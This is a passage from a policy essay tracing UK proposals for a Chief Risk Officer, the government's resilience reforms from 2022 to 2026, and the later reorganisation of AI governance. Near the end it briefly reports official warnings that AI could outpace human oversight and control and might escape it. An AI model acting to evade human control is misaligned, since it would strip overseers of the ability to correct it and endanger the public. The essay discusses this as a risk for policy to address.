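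This left the largest risk on Ord's list outside the ordinary planning system. Hargreaves was right that Britain could not solve the problem alone, but departments still have to prepare for pandemics and climate change, which Britain cannot solve alone either.

### The MPs' report

The Public Accounts Committee published its conclusions on 23 March 2022 in *Government preparedness for the COVID-19 pandemic* (2022). Its members still wanted a chief risk officer after the hearing. *MPs renew call for government to create chief risk officer role* (Markson, 2022) reported that they accused officials of "a lack of understanding" of the post and of the insight it would bring. Like Hilton and Baylon, they were concerned that nobody in government was responsible for making sure every department was ready for whole-system risks.

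The MPs' main recommendation was an independent CRO, senior enough to both advise and challenge the leaders of the civil service. The CRO would lead the risk profession, make sure government had the skills to deal with whole-system risks, and work with business and other countries. They also asked the Cabinet Office and Treasury to make departments apply the Orange Book more consistently, which Bailey had pressed for at the hearing.

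A government spokesperson defended the pandemic response and told Markson that the Covid-19 Inquiry would help shape future preparations, but did not mention the CRO. The government's formal reply followed on 27 May, according to the committee's inquiry page, *Government preparedness for the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2021).

### Three versions of the post

By spring 2022 three groups had called for a Chief Risk Officer, but they had different jobs in mind:

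| | Centre for Long-Term Resilience | House of Lords committee | Public Accounts Committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | The CRO of a private firm | An independent auditor | The chief medical and scientific officers |
| Main task | Make sure every risk has an owner and a sound plan | Set standards and audit departments against them | Lead the risk profession and advise on whole-system risks |
| Source of influence | Power to assign risks to ministers and hold them to account | Annual reports for Parliament to debate | Seniority, expertise and access to senior leaders |

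The Government Actuary's Department compared the two parliamentary versions in an April 2022 blog post, *Should the UK have a Chief Risk Officer?*. Its staff found that in both versions, accounting officers would keep ultimate responsibility for managing risks, and the CRO would deal mainly with dangers to the country rather than to the government's own operations. They therefore did not read either proposal as taking responsibility away from departments, which Chisholm had feared a CRO would do.

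The actuaries thought both versions were consistent with the three lines of defence. The Lords' version fits less neatly than they suggested, because the same office would set the standards (second-line work) and audit departments against them (third-line work). If it set a standard too low, its own audits would be unlikely to reveal the mistake. Ord, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Mercer welcomed the Lords' report as progress but still asked for a separate institute to do the auditing. However, the Lords' version would make it easier for the CRO to criticise departments openly, because the CRO would sit outside them.

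Much of the MPs' version overlapped with the head of the risk profession, a post the government had already agreed to create after Nigel Boardman's review of pandemic procurement. That made it the easiest version for Whitehall to accept, but also the easiest to weaken, because ministers could adopt the professional leadership and leave out the independent challenge.

The actuaries also raised the questions of which risks to prepare for, how much protection the country wants, and who should pay for it. However the post was designed, a CRO could only set out the options. These are political choices, and ministers would be making them while other demands competed for the same money.

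### The government's reply to the Lords

The government answered the Lords on 17 March 2022, six days before the MPs published their report. In the Cabinet Office's *Government response to Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2022), ministers accepted many of the recommendations and rejected two. They neither accepted nor rejected the proposals for the Office and the CRO. They agreed "with the principle" of stronger accountability and more checking of risk plans across government, but would not yet commit to a new body or post.

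They promised to consider both ideas once the Covid-19 Inquiry and the Crisis Capabilities Review had finished. Matthew Rycroft, the permanent secretary of the Home Office, led the review. They also repeated Chisholm's concern, warning that any change should avoid "unintentionally diminishing the accountability of those most responsible for managing risk".

In the meantime, ministers pointed to a new subcommittee of the National Security Council, which they had set up to oversee resilience, as the Lords had asked. They expected to have a head of the risk profession by April. The government would also use its Emergency Planning College to collect lessons from exercises and emergencies. Ministers agreed with the principle of investing in resilience but left the Lords' spending target to be considered in the coming strategy.

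Some of these measures did not address the Lords' criticisms. Ministers said that they already monitored the country's preparedness through regular horizon scanning, but horizon scanning is meant to spot new dangers, and a department can know about a danger for years without having a workable plan for it. The pilot also sounded milder by March. Hargreaves had talked to MPs in January about auditing departments' plans, but the Cabinet Office now proposed to test common standards, focusing on how well different agencies and levels of government worked together. That could improve the response to a flood, for example, without showing which department had failed to prepare.

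It was reasonable to want the evidence from Covid-19 before redesigning the system, since a hurried reform might have had to be undone. But the Covid-19 Inquiry did not publish its report on preparedness until July 2024, more than two years after ministers made their promise.

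## What the government created instead, 2022 to 2026

Ministers began changing other parts of the system without waiting for the Covid-19 Inquiry. The UK Government's March 2022 reply to the Lords said that the idea of a CRO would "fold into" a wider reform of risk management and national resilience. Over the next four years, the government set up two new posts, a ministerial committee and a common set of standards for departments. Several of these do part of what Ord and colleagues wanted from a CRO. This overlap does not show that *Future Proof* inspired them, because parliamentary committees and later the Inquiry were also pressing for similar changes.

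### Two posts instead of one

The Head of the risk profession works from the Treasury and leads risk management skills and practice across the civil service. Alex Chisholm had preferred this post to a CRO, and it meets part of the Public Accounts Committee's request. The post is weaker on risks that several departments share. A well-trained risk manager in the health department might notice that nobody has planned for closing schools in a pandemic, but the Head's role does not carry the authority to make the education department write a plan.

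The Head of Resilience came closer to the proposal. The government announced the post in December 2022 in its Resilience Framework, which replaced the strategy it had promised for the end of 2021. Markson reported in *Government to create new head of resilience role* (2022) that the official would guide good practice, set guidance and encourage departments to follow common standards. Departments would keep responsibility for their own risks. This sounds much like the persuasion the old Civil Contingencies Secretariat had relied on.

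In 2022 the Cabinet Office replaced the Secretariat with two units. The COBR unit, which shares its name with the government's emergency committee, leads the response to crises, while the Resilience Directorate works on longer-term preparation. The split gives some protection against what Ord and colleagues called the "tyranny of the urgent", because a bad flood should not take planners away from long-term work. But the directorate belongs to the department that coordinates everyone else's planning, so it cannot provide an independent check.

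The government also promised an annual statement to Parliament on risks and on its own performance. The Lords had wanted annual reports too, but from an outside auditor.

### Could the Head of Resilience act as a CRO?

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience's *Response to the UK Government's National Resilience Framework*, published the same week, called the Framework a welcome first step but said the government still did too little to separate the people who own risks from those who oversee them and those who check the whole system. The Framework did not mention a CRO, who would have helped with this.

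The think tank thought the Head of Resilience could do a similar job if the post had a clear and fully empowered oversight role. Its holder would also have to report both to the chair of the ministerial subcommittee on resilience, ideally the Prime Minister, and to the chair of an independent resilience institute. The think tank suggested modelling the institute on the Climate Change Committee, a statutory body that reports to Parliament from outside government.

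The post that Markson described does not meet these conditions. Its holder encourages departments to follow standards, which is a weaker power than being able to reject a plan, and the second reporting line could not exist because there was no institute. Ministers could have met the first condition mostly by giving the official more power, but the second required a new public body, which is a much larger decision.

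The think tank was also only partly satisfied with changes to the National Security Risk Assessment (NSRA). Officials had extended its time horizon from two years to five for some risks, but the think tank wanted 15 to 25 years for slow-building catastrophic and existential risks, perhaps in a separate register. The difference matters for AI because the survey that Ord and colleagues had cited gave 2040 as the median date for human-level AI, which is within 25 years of 2022 but well beyond five.

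AI has since advanced faster than many people expected. By November 2026, still within even a five-year window from 2022, the Prime Minister was warning that AI might soon be able to improve itself without human direction. The extension may therefore have been more useful than it looked, but it could help only if officials foresaw the danger, and a process that relied on recent events was poorly suited to foreseeing it.

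### Parliament keeps asking

The Lords debated their committee's report on 12 January 2023. Lord Arbuthnot opened by recalling that Roger Hargreaves had told the committee that other governments saw Britain's risk assessment as a "gold standard". Arbuthnot contrasted this with the 211,000 deaths from Covid-19, far more than the official estimate (Parallel Parliament, 2023).

Lord Browne, who had served on the committee, welcomed the Head of Resilience, the new directorate and the revived ministerial subcommittee. But in Parallel Parliament's *Preparing for Extreme Risks (RARPC Report) Debate* (2023), he complains that the Framework had taken 18 months and asks which measures were still waiting for other reviews. The government did not appoint a CRO, although Baroness Neville-Rolfe, the Cabinet Office minister who replied, called the committee's report "of the highest quality".

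The Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy had also called for a CRO with suitable powers. In evidence published by UK Parliament, a witness told the committee that this "has not happened". Using a new pathogen as an example, the witness said that someone with enough authority outside the responsible department should oversee the people who own the risk, and that independent experts who answer to Parliament should scrutinise both the overseer and the risk owners. The witness expected this to make departments more likely to act on their plans and get the money for them.

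By the end of 2023 the Centre for Long-Term Resilience was more positive about the government's progress. Its *Response to the National Resilience Framework Implementation Update* praised the return of national emergency exercises and a new Catastrophic Impact Programme, which would clarify who owned complex and catastrophic risks. The government also planned to consult outside experts more systematically on the NSRA. These measures addressed faults that Hilton and others had found before the pandemic. The Centre still asked for a CRO, three separate lines of defence and a statutory institute. It also wanted officials to rate the country's vulnerability to sudden emergencies, as they had begun to do for slower, chronic risks. *Future Proof* had proposed this as one of the CRO's main tasks.

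### The body the government refused to create

In July 2024 the Covid-19 Inquiry recommended an independent statutory body for whole-system emergencies. It would advise ministers, assess how well prepared the country was and recommend improvements. The body was similar to the Office for Preparedness and Resilience that the Lords had proposed in 2021, and would have done much of what Ord and colleagues wanted from their institute. A future government would also have found it harder to close because it was statutory.

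The Labour government rejected the body in January 2025. The previous government had promised in 2022 to reconsider the Lords' ideas after the Inquiry. Labour instead offered a Cabinet committee called the National Security Council (Resilience), shared leadership by the Cabinet Office on whole-system risks, and panels of outside experts, due to start in April 2026.

The committee fills the gap left when the previous group of ministers on threats and hazards stopped meeting in 2017. The Cabinet Office's *List of Cabinet Committees and their membership* (2021, updated September 2026) names eleven members, including the Chancellor and the home, defence and health secretaries. Ministers of this rank can settle disputes that an official could not. The education and transport secretaries are not on the list, although a pandemic would affect schools and travel from the start.

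The Prime Minister is not a member either. The chair is the First Secretary of State, who also runs the Cabinet Office and sits on five other Cabinet committees. A chair with so many other duties may struggle to find time for dangers that seem remote. Ord and colleagues wanted a full-time official to solve this problem.

Sharing the lead with the Cabinet Office addresses a different weakness by making someone at the centre of government responsible for the parts of a crisis that no single department covers. But the Cabinet Office then co-owns the largest risks while also overseeing everyone else's plans, as if a bank's CRO ran part of its lending business. The Inquiry's independent body would have provided an outside check on this arrangement.

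The expert panels were the government's closest equivalent to the independent institute. Outside specialists can challenge officials' assumptions, such as the belief that health officials could contain a new coronavirus. But ministers can stop consulting a panel more easily than they can abolish a body that Parliament created by law.

### Common standards at last

On 26 November 2026 the government filled another gap with the Cabinet Office's *Lead Government Department Expectations Set* (2026). The 79-page document covers what a lead department should do at each stage of an emergency, from preparation to recovery, and how other departments should support it. It also covers the Cabinet Office's role in leading on catastrophes that affect the whole system.

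A shared baseline is a first step towards the set process for checking plans that Hilton and Baylon found missing. Departments should then find it harder to claim that a thin plan is normal. The Cabinet Office wants departments to use the standards for "self-assessment and assurance", but self-assessment works best when a department wants to find its own mistakes. The health department left its 2011 pandemic strategy unchanged after Exercise Cygnus, which suggests that self-assessment is not always enough.

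### Who is responsible for AI?

The official list of lead departments is a poor guide to which department leads on AI risks. The list dates from August 2023 and appears on the web page for the Cabinet Office's *UK National Leadership for Risk Identification, Emergency Preparedness, Response and Recovery* (2011). In late November 2026 the page still carried an instruction to use the list with the 2023 risk register, although the Cabinet Office's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026) had come out in July.

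The departments had changed as well. Andy Burnham became Prime Minister in July 2026 and within days abolished the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) sets out where most of its work went. Ball (2026), in *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance*, adds some of the detail on AI:

| Part of government | AI work since July 2026 |
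|---|---|
| Cabinet Office | AI strategy, use of AI in the public sector, the AI Security Institute |
| Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet | A new AI Taskforce, with a prime ministerial adviser on AI |
| Business department | AI adoption and preparedness, frontier and emerging technologies |
| Culture department | The government's AI incubator, online safety, disinformation |

Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI policy, also gained the right to attend Cabinet, but not as a full member. Ball was unsure how much of this work Narayan would oversee day to day, and thought Burnham might have spread AI policy so thinly "that no one is able to grasp it".

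The Cabinet Office now leads on most of this work, which is an improvement if the aim is to have someone near the Prime Minister paying attention. But the department is also responsible for increasing the civil service's use of AI, for the institute that tests AI for dangers, and for overseeing national resilience. It describes the taskforce's purpose in terms of growth, prosperity and better public services. An official who warned that a system was too dangerous to use could therefore be criticising one of their own department's main projects.

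The AI Security Institute gives the government far more technical knowledge than Ord's three-person AI unit would have had. It can evaluate advanced models and brief the Prime Minister directly. On 29 November 2026 it wrote to Burnham that AI companies were using AI to build their next models. It believed, with great uncertainty, that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it. Byrne's transcript, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026), records Burnham reading parts of the letter to MPs the next day.

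The institute's power over the companies is much weaker. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), Burnham asked AI companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with independent evaluation. Liam Byrne, an MP questioning Burnham, said that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an evaluator's published evidence about how the company uses AI to keep AI safe. If he is right, companies that cooperate voluntarily may still withhold the evidence outsiders most need to see.

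The institute said that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

The institute mainly examines the companies' models, whereas the National Extreme Risks Institute that Ord and colleagues proposed would have examined the government's own plans. The institute could find that a model fails a safety test, for example, while the energy department still has no plan for a power network that depends on that model.

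### The Prime Minister's AI committee

Burnham told MPs on 30 November that he would chair a new Cabinet committee on AI, to pursue its benefits and manage it safely. The September list did not include such a committee. He said he was acting because of the speed of recent progress, and credited former Prime Minister Rishi Sunak with founding the AI Security Institute.

*Future Proof* left open what happens when a minister refuses to improve an inadequate plan. The committee could settle this, because a Prime Minister can overrule the minister. On AI, this gives the committee more authority than any official could have.

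The committee is vulnerable because it depends on the Prime Minister, who is very busy. Ball lists Burnham's priorities on taking office as the cost of living, devolution and the funding of social care. A successor might drop the committee, as earlier ministers dropped the one on threats and hazards. While the Prime Minister's attention is on AI, the committee does nothing about engineered pandemics or other extreme risks.

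Money is less of a problem than it was. The latest Budget provided £500 million for testing advanced AI, for AI-based cyber defences, and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils. That is about 60 times the annual cost of Ord's whole scheme, although only some of it is for AI safety.

After a recent cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions, which he thought was probably carried out with the help of AI, Burnham also asked the Cabinet Secretary to commission a rapid review of every department's cyber defences. A CRO's office would have been expected to make such checks routinely, before an attack.

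### What the Lords and the auditors found in November 2026

Two weeks earlier, the new House of Lords National Resilience Committee had concluded that the government seemed complacent and the country underprepared. Its report, *Are we ready?* (2026), counts dozens of committees, strategies and frameworks with "resilience" in their names, and finds that most do not connect with one another. The committee thought the system lacked leadership.

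They asked for a Cabinet minister responsible only for resilience, supported by a Chief Resilience Officer at permanent secretary level. The title has the same initials as the Chief Risk Officer proposed in 2021, but Ord and colleagues wanted an official with some independence from ministers, who could hold them to account. The Chief Resilience Officer would support a minister and depend on that minister's influence. The new proposal is stronger on rank, though, because a permanent secretary could deal with the heads of other departments as an equal, and Ord had budgeted for someone more junior.

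The House of Lords National Resilience Committee also disagreed with its predecessor, which had rejected a minister for resilience as too junior and short of money. A seat in the Cabinet would give the minister more rank but not a budget. A dedicated minister would, however, be free of the First Secretary of State's many other duties. The committee also wanted the Prime Minister to deliver the annual statement on resilience, which would make a lack of progress more embarrassing.

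Its main concerns were war, cyberattacks, supply chains and several emergencies happening at once. AI came up as something that makes other threats worse, in a warning from the head of MI5 that it was "supercharging" dangers from cyberattacks to biological weapons. A minister appointed on this basis might do little work on the risk of AI escaping human control.

Governments normally reply to Lords committees within two months, so a reply would be due by mid-January 2027. The new standards for lead departments came out ten days after the report, but they are so long that officials must have started work on them well before it was published.

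On 18 November, the National Audit Office published *Risk management in government*. The report credits the Risk Centre of Excellence, which helps public bodies manage risk, and finds that many of these bodies have improved in recent years. Most of the progress was in tools, frameworks and processes. Organisations still varied widely in whether they used risk information to make decisions, how they handled risks that crossed departmental boundaries, and how well they responded to new threats.

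The auditors looked at every kind of risk, including fraud and late projects, so their findings do not directly measure how well the government prepares for catastrophes. They saw the most progress in tools, frameworks and processes, which are probably what a Head of the risk profession can most easily improve. Progress was still uneven on cross-departmental risks, which were the main reason for wanting a CRO.
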